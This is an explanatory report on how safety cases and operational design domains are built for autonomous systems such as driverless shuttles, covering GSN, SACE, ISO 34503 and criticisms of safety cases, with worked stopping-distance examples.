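# Safety assurance arguments for autonomous systems operating in their real environments

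## What is a safety case, and why is the environment the hard part for an autonomous system?

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Companies that run nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, the British Ministry of Defence uses them for military equipment, and developers of autonomous systems now write them too. An autonomous system can make decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless car, a survey drone, a ship without a crew, or a robot that carries parcels around an office. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

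A safety case is most commonly defined as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that gives readers convincing, understandable and valid grounds for believing a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The definition comes from a British defence standard, and the Ministry of Defence reproduces it in its online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York adopt it for autonomous systems in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026).

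The environment is therefore part of the claim. A month of trouble-free trials in an office corridor is good evidence that a robot is safe in that office, but poor evidence that it is safe in general. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from MISRA, a consortium of carmakers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, limits its top claim about a transport service to "the intended environments" and states that the claim does not extend to use anywhere else.

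Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry after the Windscale accident of 1957 and to the Robens report of 1972, which argued that whoever creates a risk should have to control it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. After an explosion killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade reportable accidents there had fallen by more than 75 per cent. This record is encouraging, but it comes from fixed installations run by trained staff, so it is weak evidence that safety cases will work as well for machines that move among the public.

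### Claims, evidence and hazards

The office parcel robot, which Hawkins and colleagues often use as an example, can illustrate the basic terms of a safety case. A claim is a statement that needs support from further claims or from evidence, such as "The robot stops before it hits a person standing in its path." Evidence is the material that supports a claim, such as the logs of several hundred braking tests in the office corridor or a calculation of stopping distance. ASEMS also allows historical records and expert judgement as evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and Rushby stresses that its steps are seldom proofs. A step can give strong reason to accept a claim and still leave some doubt, so an assessor has to judge how much remains.

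For years engineers wrote these arguments as continuous prose, and reviewers struggled with them. Rushby quotes three specialists who reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument. In the early 1990s, researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents the argument as a diagram. A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A parallelogram, called a strategy, explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and a circle, called a solution, points to an item of evidence. A context box records the conditions under which a claim holds.

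The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a small argument fragment whose strategy is to argue that the developers have eliminated every hazard. Beside the strategy is an oval marked A, for assumption, with the text "All credible hazards have been identified". In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. A reviewer might accept this one for a simple machine in a locked room, but the argument for a robot that works among people depends almost entirely on it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a separate argument, with its own evidence, that the list of hazards is good enough. The diagram cannot supply that argument or evidence, and the Working Group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

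A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the robot rolling towards someone its sensors have missed. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Suppose, as Hawkins and colleagues do, that the robot fails to detect something in its path and drives on. Hitting an adult may cause a bruise or a cut, while hitting a small child may break bones. If the robot does detect the obstacle and slows down, its wheels may slip on a wet floor, so that it reaches the obstacle faster than its designers expected. The risk therefore changes with the people and the floor, even though the machine and its software stay the same.

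Hawkins and colleagues take a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, leaving others to decide how low the risk must be. They note that people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous system as from its human-operated equivalent, so comparing the two directly may not settle the question.

Engineers also need the terms "scene" and "scenario" to describe the environment precisely. *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, by Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, defines a scene as a snapshot of the fixed surroundings, the things that move or could move, the state of everyone and everything taking part, and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes. An office corridor with furniture, artificial light, a robot and some staff is a scene. It becomes a scenario when the robot and a member of staff approach the same right-angled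 corner from opposite directions. Safety engineers analyse scenarios as well as scenes because a snapshot taken two seconds before the robot and the person meet might look harmless.

### What autonomy changes

Conventional systems also operate in complicated environments, but they often have an operator who deals with whatever the designers failed to foresee, as Hawkins and colleagues point out. A bus driver who finds a fallen branch across the road, or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side, will usually cope, although no one wrote a requirement for either situation. The safety case for the bus can rely on that ability without mentioning it. If there is no driver, the developers have to build some replacement for that ability into the vehicle and then argue that the replacement works.

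Some autonomous systems still depend on people for part of their safety. The office robot relies on a person to load its parcels safely, and some cars drive themselves only in traffic jams and under defined conditions. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers of such systems to write down which responsibilities belong to the machine and which to the human. Without that division, the argument for the machine's safety may rely on the human to watch the road, while the argument about the human's role relies on the machine to do it.

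An autonomous system also acts on information from its sensors and software, which can be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish the real-world state from what they call the "belief state", the system's internal picture of its surroundings. If a car entering a roundabout has a belief state that omits a cyclist who is there, it may pull out and hit them. If the belief state includes a cyclist who isn't there, the car may stop needlessly and be hit from behind. The needless stop is likely to do less damage than hitting a cyclist, but the risk means the car can't simply be programmed to stop whenever it is in doubt. A system can also make an unsafe choice when its belief state is accurate. For example, an autonomous insulin pump could correctly detect a rise in blood sugar but leave the infusion rate unchanged.

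Better sensors narrow the gap between a system's picture of its surroundings and reality, but they don't close it. Ulbrich and colleagues argue that only a simulated world can contain a complete and certain scene. A real vehicle always has a partial view from its own position, and vehicles that share their data still have only a set of partial views. They give the example of a statue, which a perception system may not be able to tell from a pedestrian standing still. Hawkins and colleagues note that some sensors, including lidar, cannot detect translucent walls and doors. In *Making the case for safety*, a 2020 post for the York research programme AAIP, Simon Burton of Bosch describes how a few carefully placed stickers can lead a camera system to read a stop sign as a 70 km/h speed limit.

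In all of these cases, the motors, brakes and computers work as their makers intended, and someone may still get hurt. Burton calls such weaknesses functional insufficiencies, and the usual evidence that components are reliable does not address them. Safety here depends on how the whole system behaves in front of a particular door or sign, so the developers have to know which doors and signs it will meet.

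Developers cannot list every scenario that an autonomous system might meet on an urban street, though they might come close in a closed warehouse. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the set of possible scenarios is too large to specify exhaustively. If a street is described by twenty features, such as the weather, the road surface and the number of cyclists, and each feature can take five values, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion static scenes. A coarser description reduces the number but hides differences that matter, and a finer one makes the analysis unmanageable. Any such list also leaves out features that nobody thought of. Rushby makes the general point that developers have finite resources with which to explore potentially infinite possibilities, and can never offer an absolute guarantee.

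Developers usually respond by limiting the safety claim to the conditions in which they have designed the system to operate autonomously. The statement of those conditions is called the operational design domain, or ODD. MISRA quotes the wording of SAE, the engineering society whose levels of driving automation the industry uses, under which an ODD includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" as well as features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. Hawkins and colleagues, whose guidance also covers robots and medical devices, call the ODD an operational domain model. An ODD makes the task of arguing for safety smaller, since a vehicle that never goes out at night needs no argument about oncoming headlights, but the task is still not finite. Some scenarios within the limits will go unidentified, and nobody will have designed protection against them.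 The conditions the system meets in service, called the actual operating environment, may also differ from those the ODD describes.

### A shuttle on a campus

An invented example, with illustrative figures, shows the difficulty. A driverless shuttle carries students and staff along a fixed route on a university campus, with no attendant on board. Pedestrians, cyclists and delivery vans share the route. The ODD allows the shuttle to run only in daylight, at up to 25 km/h, and in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour. It excludes snow.

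Even this short list takes some defending, because its limits depend on one another. The distance a vehicle needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate at which it slows down. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 6.9 metres every second. With a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 11.5 metres to stop. If a wet road cuts the braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 15.5. Rain may at the same time shorten the distance at which the sensors pick out a pedestrian. So a limit of 25 km/h is defensible in the heaviest permitted rain only if the sensors can reliably find a small child more than 15.5 metres away in that rain. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point about the gap that an autonomous car keeps from the vehicle ahead: the calculation relies on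 assumptions about braking and friction, and developers must validate those assumptions and record them in the safety case.

The list also omits fog, wet leaves and the crowd on graduation day. Its "daylight" entry includes low winter sun shining straight into a camera. "Pedestrians" may be too broad, since Hawkins and colleagues want children and adults to be separate elements of the domain for a shuttle bus in pedestrian areas. The weather can also change between two stops.

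The safety case for the shuttle has to establish three things. First, the limits are right, meaning that they account for everything on the route that affects safety and that the shuttle can do its job in all the conditions they allow. Second, the shuttle is safe inside those limits, including in scenarios its developers never wrote down. Third, it stays safe at the limits and beyond them. MISRA's claim covers only the intended environment, whereas Hawkins and colleagues also require a claim about operation outside it. Their approach suits the shuttle better because a shower could turn into a cloudburst halfway round the route, taking the shuttle outside its ODD with passengers on board.

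## How is the whole argument built?

SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues that reached version 1.1 in July 2026, includes an outline for the argument. The outline is a set of safety case patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks that developers fill in for their own system. The table below shows the main claims at the top of the outline, filled in for the campus shuttle, with SACE's labels.

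| Label | Claim for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| G0 | The shuttle is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life. |
| G1 | The shuttle is sufficiently safe when it drives itself along the campus route in daylight, at up to 25 km/h, in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour and without snow. |
| G3 | The developers have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario in those conditions, such as the shuttle keeping its speed when a child steps out from behind a delivery van. |
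| G4 | The shuttle's design and development satisfy its safe operating concept. |
| G7 | The shuttle remains sufficiently safe outside those conditions, for example when a cloudburst exceeds the rain limit. |

The developers support G0 by arguing separately about the time the shuttle spends inside its defined operating context (G1) and the time it spends outside (G7). The context consists of the ODD, the tasks the shuttle performs on its own and the scenarios it may meet while doing them. G7 covers both planned and accidental departures from that context, so it applies when a technician drives the shuttle back to the depot by hand.

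Within the context, the argument depends on hazardous scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues describe each one by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. A child behind a van is therefore only part of a hazardous scenario, which also includes the shuttle's decision to keep its speed.

In the safe operating concept, the developers specify how the shuttle must behave so that these scenarios do not end in harm. It might include the requirement "When a person is in its path, the shuttle shall stop before reaching them." Requirements at this level describe behaviour that a bystander could see, and those for components such as the brakes and cameras come later. The concept can also set tighter limits for a damaged vehicle. In one of SACE's examples, a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed, using its short-range ones, until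 it has taken its passengers somewhere safe.

G3 and G4 guard against different mistakes. If the developers wrote a requirement to stop for pedestrians but forgot cyclists, the shuttle could meet every requirement, making G4 true, and still hit a cyclist.

### From the vehicle down to its parts

A second pattern supports G4 by working down through the levels of the design, which Hawkins and colleagues call tiers. The top tier is the whole vehicle, the next might contain its sensing, control and braking systems, and the one after that the individual cameras and lidar units. For each safety requirement at every tier, the developers claim that the design addresses it (G5). They support that claim with direct evidence (G8), the same kind of claim one tier down (G9), or both.

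For the requirement to stop for a person, suppose the sensors need 0.2 seconds to report a child, the control software 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes 0.2 seconds to take hold. That adds up to the half-second delay assumed earlier, which gave a stopping distance of about 15.5 metres on a wet road. The developers could then require the sensors to detect a small child 18 metres away in the heaviest permitted rain, leaving a margin of 2.5 metres.

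Suppose that the only suitable camera on the market needs 0.4 seconds. The stopping distance grows to about 16.9 metres and the margin shrinks to 1.1 metres. Lowering the top speed to 23 km/h would cut the distance to about 14.7 metres, but it would also change the ODD and therefore the claim at G1. Hawkins and colleagues expect this kind of backtracking, especially when developers buy components that cannot meet the original requirements.

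Design choices also create new dangers, so each tier has a further claim that the developers have managed any hazardous failures the design introduces (G6). For example, a wiper that keeps rain off the lidar could stick halfway across the lens and block part of its view.

Meaning can also get lost between tiers. "A person" in the vehicle's requirement may become "an object of the class pedestrian" in the camera's requirement, which may not cover someone in a wheelchair. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to explain why meeting the lower requirements would satisfy the higher one, not just link each requirement to its parent.

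### Why the lists need arguments of their own

G3 is a claim about every hazardous scenario, but the developers can only work through the ones on their list, so G3 depends on a separate argument that the list is good enough. Hawkins and colleagues mark such places in the diagram with a small black square, called an assurance claim point. Each square stands for a confidence argument, which is a separate argument that the marked item can be trusted.

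The operating context needs a confidence argument for a similar reason. Suppose nobody thought of fog when writing the shuttle's ODD. That omission would defeat both halves of the safety case. The argument for G7 would not apply to a foggy morning, because fog would fall within the written limits, and G1 would have no evidence from fog to support it.

Many of the patterns in SACE are confidence arguments because SACE treats managing uncertainty as important in autonomous systems. *Risk Management Core* (2023) also calls for confidence arguments in automated driving, and says that whoever approves a vehicle should have both these and the primary argument in writing.

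The evidence for a confidence argument is usually less conclusive than a braking test. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having an independent, experienced person review the hazard list and doing further analysis, for example in simulation. These checks can expose gaps, but a reviewer with the same training as the developers may well overlook the same things.

### What SACE leaves to others

SACE relies on others to define "sufficiently safe", and agreeing on a definition is hard. Hawkins and colleagues describe a public consultation by the Law Commission in Britain in which none of three proposed standards for a self-driving car won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver.

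The guidance also covers only work done before the system enters service, although G0 is a claim about the system's whole life. A developer who completed every step in SACE would still need further arguments about maintenance, software updates and changes to the route to fully support G0. SACE also deals with only one system at a time. It covers the shuttle's interactions with other machines, but not the extra risks of a group of shuttles that share information and coordinate their movements.

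The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance* lists companion methods from York that supply some of the missing parts: AMLAS for components that use machine learning, PRAISE for ethical acceptability, and the BIG Argument, which joins the methods into a single case.

### Other ways to arrange the argument

Developers can structure the argument in several ways. Waymo (2025), the robotaxi company, acknowledges that its industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that there is no standard for constructing GSN arguments about automated vehicles. The most useful distinction between the structures is where in the argument they address the environment.

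UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, leaves the structure of the argument largely to the developer. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes it as prompting engineers with questions along the lines of "Have you considered this?" The standard also calls for a plan to monitor the safety case in service using safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. Developers can therefore still correct an assumption about the environment after launch, the point at which SACE stops.

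Wagner and Carlan's framework is a template for meeting UL 4600, which their employer, Edge Case Research, helped to write. Its top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain (ODD). Three branches support this claim. "Live It Right" covers the organisation's safety culture, "Engineer It Right" covers the vehicle's design, and "Operate It Right" covers the handling of hazards discovered on the road.

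This framework represents the environment largely as a set of rates. For each hazard, the engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that combine to cause it, and estimate how often each condition occurs. Suppose low sun blinds the shuttle's camera on one trip in 100, and a pedestrian steps out at the critical moment on one trip in 50. If the two are independent, they coincide on one trip in 5,000. Records from the first winter might show that low sun is three times as common as the engineers thought, which would raise the figure to three in 5,000. They might also show that the sun is lowest just as afternoon lectures end and the paths fill up, in which case the two conditions aren't independent and the engineers were wrong to multiply their rates. If the risk stays too high, the company can restrict the route, for instance to avoid school zones and cycle lanes.

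Wagner and Carlan accept that a company will have too little crash data at launch to be confident in its most important indicators. They would let it deploy based on its testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and commitment to act on feedback. This is realistic, since the data can come only from driving, but the public bears some of the remaining uncertainty. The argument depends on the company's willingness to ground its vehicles when an indicator turns bad.

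The German project VVM, which Bosch and BMW coordinated, gives the environment a more central place. Its position paper, VV Methods (2024), deals with urban driving and proposes to represent the whole ODD by a limited set of "core scenarios", which should not overlap and should together be sufficiently complete. Engineers use the same set to look for hazards, to design the vehicle and to test it, so scenarios considered in the hazard analysis are also carried through to testing. The safety case then has to show that the set covers the real streets.

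VV Methods states that the project has a formal proof that its method can generate a sufficiently complete model of the ODD. Such a proof relies on a description of the streets and cannot guarantee that the description is right. The project's other check is more persuasive. Engineers compare the model with recordings of real traffic and look for anything that does not fit. What this comparison can establish depends on how much traffic they record and where.

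SACE, the Edge Case framework and VVM are largely compatible. A developer could use VVM's core scenarios to support G3 and Edge Case's indicators to extend G0 beyond launch. But Edge Case's top claim, like MISRA's, covers only operation within the ODD, so the shuttle would still need SACE's G7.

### Writing the doubts into the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby developed another approach, which focuses more on the quality of the reasoning than on its subject matter. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) keeps the familiar claims, arguments and evidence but adds a systematic search for defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the support for a claim is inadequate.

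For example, the shuttle's developers may claim that its sensors detect a small child 18 metres away in heavy rain, and offer the results of tests under sprinklers as evidence. A log entry showing that the sensors missed a child-sized dummy at 16 metres would rebut the claim. Finding that sprinklers produce larger drops than rain does would undercut it, because the tests would no longer be good evidence for the claim, even if the sensors work well. The developers could answer with a side claim, a supporting statement that justifies a step in the reasoning. Here, it would be that the sprinklers impair the sensors at least as much as natural rain on the campus does, and it would also need evidence.

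The developers have to resolve each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They aim for what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, a state in which no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. Developers of a machine that operates on public streets can work towards this state but can't expect to reach it, because unexpected conditions, such as snow in April, keep producing credible new information.

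Assurance 2.0 has no fixed place for the environment. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) see this as part of a wider gap, the lack of a standard way to ensure that a safety case covers every relevant topic. The team, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, borrows six headings from factory quality control: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Engineers work through all six in every phase, from writing requirements to operating the vehicle. They therefore consider the environment each time, but the heading helps them much less than VVM's scenarios do in deciding what the environment contains.

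### What two developers have published

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the first four levels of its safety argument in GSN. It inherited the framework from Uber's self-driving division, which it bought in 2021. Wagner and Carlan list the argument's five main claims: the vehicle is proficient in normal operation, the vehicle is fail-safe, the vehicle is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the company continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle, and the company is trustworthy. None of these claims refers to the environment, although judging whether a vehicle is proficient in normal operation requires knowing which roads and weather count as normal.

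Waymo's top-level goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the car industry. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into three groups. Some come from the vehicle's architecture, such as a blind spot between sensors, some from its driving behaviour, such as passing too close to a cyclist, and the rest from running the service, such as unsecured cargo. Waymo sets out its claims in tables of ordinary prose instead of diagrams. Its version of a confidence argument, the Case Credibility Assessment, examines the reasoning from the top down and the evidence from the bottom up. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), the bottom-up part includes a check on whether the evidence is representative and applicable.

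*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's safety case, which branches into twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. For each criterion, Waymo argues that it is reasonable and that the company's methods can credibly show whether the vehicles meet it. A steering committee weighs the results together, without adding them up into a single figure, and recommends a decision to a safety board. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked a deployment.

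When Waymo approves a release, it can also adjust the environment in which the software will operate. Two cities may both have rain within the permitted range, but one may have far more of it, and Waymo may know less about how its vehicles perform there. The board can therefore exclude dense fog from a release, introduce the software gradually, and limit the miles that the fleet drives in each city. This approach is more realistic than a bare list of permitted conditions because it accounts for exposure, meaning how often the vehicles meet each condition. However, halving the miles halves the expected number of collisions without reducing the danger to a pedestrian who steps in front of one of the cars.

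Outsiders can study how this argument is structured but cannot check its conclusion, because the 2025 paper omits the numerical targets and the 2023 paper describes itself as an account of methods, not results.

### The case against safety cases

People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is a prominent critic of safety cases for this reason. Favarò and colleagues took up her objection in 2023, describing the worry that companies assemble the safety case after the fact and include only favourable evidence.

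The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod, XV230, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. The fleet did have a long record, but that record did not show what would happen if fuel leaked near a hot pipe.

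Developers of driverless vehicles can make the same mistake. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report from their own experience that carmakers widely treat the safety argument as something to finish at the end of development. Citing the Nimrod Review, they warn that teams who collect evidence first will build an argument around whatever they have. For example, a company that has driven ten million miles in sunny suburbs will be tempted to base its case mainly on those miles, even if it is about to launch somewhere with snow.

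Their remedy is to develop the argument and the vehicle together from the beginning, so that engineers can still change the design when they find a gap in the argument. They contrast ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic failures, with UL 4600. Engineers can read ISO 26262 as allowing a safety case just before deployment, and UL 4600 as making the safety case the basis of development. Starting early removes one cause of wishful thinking, though not all of it, because a team that finds a serious gap a week before launch has a strong incentive to explain it away.

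Independent review is another common reply. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo's safety case comes from a team that neither developed nor runs the methods described in it. The owners of those methods check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer then looks for bias. All of them work within the company, so Waymo has also brought in outsiders. *Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs* (Waymo, 2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited Waymo's safety case programme over several months. Gatik, which runs driverless freight, had commissioned an outside audit of its safety case a year earlier and promised to publish the findings, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024).

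The value of an audit depends on what the auditors examine. EVMagz reports that TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against an industry guide to assessing safety cases and the international standard ISO 15026-2. That standard sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of a safety case, but a safety case can meet them and still omit a hazard. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised the firm for supporting the sign-off without properly checking the work.

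Searching for defeaters is a better answer to confirmation bias because it has people inside the project look for faults while there is still time to act. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper by the developers of Assurance 2.0, recommends that teams write counterclaims and whole counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. The shuttle's developers could ask two colleagues to spend a month building the strongest possible case against launching it. If that case turned out weak, it would be some evidence that the shuttle is safe, provided the two were competent and free to report findings that would embarrass their employer.

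Knowing when to stop looking for defeaters is harder. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters the team has identified and x is the number it has resolved. A score of 7|9 shows that two defeaters remain unresolved, but not whether they concern minor damage or a death. A score of 9|9 may mean that the team searched thoroughly or that it failed to think of other defeaters, and finding a tenth makes the score look worse even though the team has done its job well. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. Chen and colleagues favour the method but list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its unsolved problems.

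There is also little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the evidence inconclusive, citing Sujan and Habli, who study safety cases in healthcare and point out that statistically meaningful data are difficult to obtain. Safety cases also vary so much between industries that researchers cannot easily tell whether the document, the process of writing it or the surrounding culture makes the difference. Offshore accidents fell after Piper Alpha, but it is hard to attribute the fall to safety cases because no matching set of platforms operated without them. Sujan and Habli remain optimistic about using safety cases in digital healthcare, but only if the organisations also make "far-reaching structural changes".

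## How are operating limits defined and written into the argument?

The main claim of a safety case holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), whatever structure developers choose for the case. They therefore have to write the ODD precisely enough for two readers to agree on whether a given street on a given morning lies inside it. For road vehicles, the main international standard is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which provides a taxonomy of the features an ODD can mention.

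The taxonomy has three main groups. Scenery covers everything with a fixed position, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because it stays in one place even though its state changes. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each group branches into finer attributes, and developers decide how much detail to specify. Under ISO's rules, an ODD that includes a broad attribute also includes everything beneath it, so one that permits "rainfall" permits a cloudburst. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, its developer has to state that limit in the ODD. Zones work the same way, so "the campus" would include the car parks and loading bays unless the ODD excludes them.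 Vague wording therefore creates more work for the developer, who needs evidence for every condition the ODD permits.

Limits can also depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Limits can include time as well, so an ODD might allow heavy rain for up to two minutes.

ISO 34503 drew on an earlier British specification, PAS 1883:2020. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British government, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA found that specification useful on weather but short on detail about things that move, with "traffic" covering cars, cyclists, pedestrians and animals alike. BSI, the British standards body, has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard, as its *Operational design domain* (2025) explains. BSI says the new edition's scope includes extra attributes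 for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, which partly answers HORIBA MIRA's criticism. The new edition also has detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time.

A short ODD for the campus shuttle might look like this, with illustrative figures.

| Group | Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | The mapped campus route | All other roads and paths |
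| Scenery | Surface | Asphalt or paving, dry or wet | Ice, lying snow, standing water |
| Environment | Light | Sunrise to sunset | Sunset to sunrise |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 5 mm/h | Heavier rain |
| Environment | Snowfall | None | Any |
| Environment | Fog | Visibility of 50 m or more | Visibility below 50 m |
| Dynamic | Shuttle speed | Up to 25 km/h, or 15 km/h when visibility is below 200 m | Higher speeds |
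| Dynamic | Other road users | Adults, children, wheelchair users, cyclists, delivery vans | Crowds on graduation day |

The lower speed in fog follows from the stopping distance. At 15 km/h on a wet road, the shuttle needs about 6.4 metres to stop. If fog cut the sensors' required 18-metre range in half, the shuttle could still stop with about 2.5 metres to spare.

The table doesn't mention horses, so readers also need to know how to treat anything it leaves out. A restrictive definition limits the ODD to what is listed, which puts a horse outside it, while a permissive definition includes everything that isn't excluded, which puts a horse inside. The restrictive reading is safer for G1, the claim about operation within the context, because nobody has gathered evidence about horses. But it doesn't help if the shuttle meets a horse, because developers who never thought of horses won't have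 designed the shuttle to recognise one as a reason to stop.

### What a machine-readable ODD adds

Software cannot reliably check an ODD that exists only as prose. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) translated the ISO taxonomy into Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. For each system, developers fill in a template that lists the attributes with default values and permitted ranges. The template in their example caps speed limits at 30. When they entered 31, the software reported which rule the value broke and did not produce an ODD. The template has no default for which side of the road vehicles drive on, so developers have to specify it.

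These checks catch slips that a reviewer might miss, and templates save teams from copying entries by hand. Skoglund and colleagues judged that their method only partly met their criteria for readability, managing safety requirements and supporting tests. Pkl has no built-in version management, so developers need other tools to record who changed a limit and why. For the shuttle, a file might contain the number 15 without any link to the stopping-distance calculation behind it, and an engineer could later raise it to 20 without knowing what depended on it.

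Companies also need to be able to read each other's files. ASAM (2025), an association that sets standards for vehicle development tools, released the first version of a common format, OpenODD, in April 2025. Developers can use it to describe an ODD and the place where a vehicle will run, and to convert these descriptions between formats such as spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format. Volkswagen has begun to use OpenODD in its driverless vehicle programme, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

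Once an ODD is in a formal language, software can also check it for contradictions. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true. If no such values exist, the ODD contradicts itself. Given a description of the vehicle's current surroundings, the tool can also check whether they fit the ODD. Rafie and colleagues tested up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

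Their main example, a parking assistant, also shows what such a check cannot catch. The ODD requires a space longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes spaces where the surface is snowy or has a puddle and the location is also either on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver correctly rejects a snowy space on the shoulder. But because the rule joins the surface and location conditions with "and", a snowy space anywhere else would pass. The engineers may have intended this, or they may have meant "or", and the solver cannot determine which.

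Missing readings are also dangerous, because a solver of this kind looks for any values that would satisfy the rules. If the surface sensor failed and sent nothing, the solver could fill in "dry" and place the vehicle inside its ODD. Engineers would have to add a rule that treats a missing reading as a reason to stop.

An earlier concept paper from ASAM distinguishes the completeness of an ODD from the completeness of the taxonomy it is based on. Software can confirm that developers have made a decision about every attribute in the taxonomy, but the taxonomy itself can never be exhaustive. A tool would therefore detect that the shuttle's ODD has no entry for wind, which is in the ISO taxonomy, but would not detect a missing entry for something nobody has classified.

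### The ODD and the real campus

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions in the place where the system will work. A third term, current operational domain, refers to the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. Over months of service, these conditions make up the actual operating environment.

HORIBA MIRA wants the target domain to name the actual route, because some hazards are specific to a place. One person it consulted gave the example of a route past an eye hospital or a school. The company would not let a developer test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then run it in Milton Keynes. Some survey respondents objected that testing at each location would make it hard to expand, and wanted to "approve once, deploy anywhere". HORIBA MIRA considered this unrealistic for the foreseeable future, but would accept less testing on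 a new route if the developer had good evidence from similar ones.

Its report also describes two ways of writing an ODD, which it takes from an American industry consortium. In the top-down approach, developers choose abstract conditions and then look for a place that fits them. In the bottom-up approach, they choose a place and record what is there. The consortium recommends the bottom-up approach, which makes it easier to identify the objects and scenarios that matter. For the shuttle, developers would walk the route before filling in the table.

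Suppose the manufacturer sells the shuttle to a second university and changes only the name of the route in the ODD. The first campus was flat, and the table has no entry for slope, although the ISO taxonomy includes it. The new campus has a hill with a 10 per cent gradient. Going downhill on a wet road, the shuttle brakes at only about 1 metre per second squared. It therefore needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 km/h, but its sensors are only required to detect a child 18 metres away. This makes the shuttle dangerous on the hill, even though every test from the first campus is still accurate.

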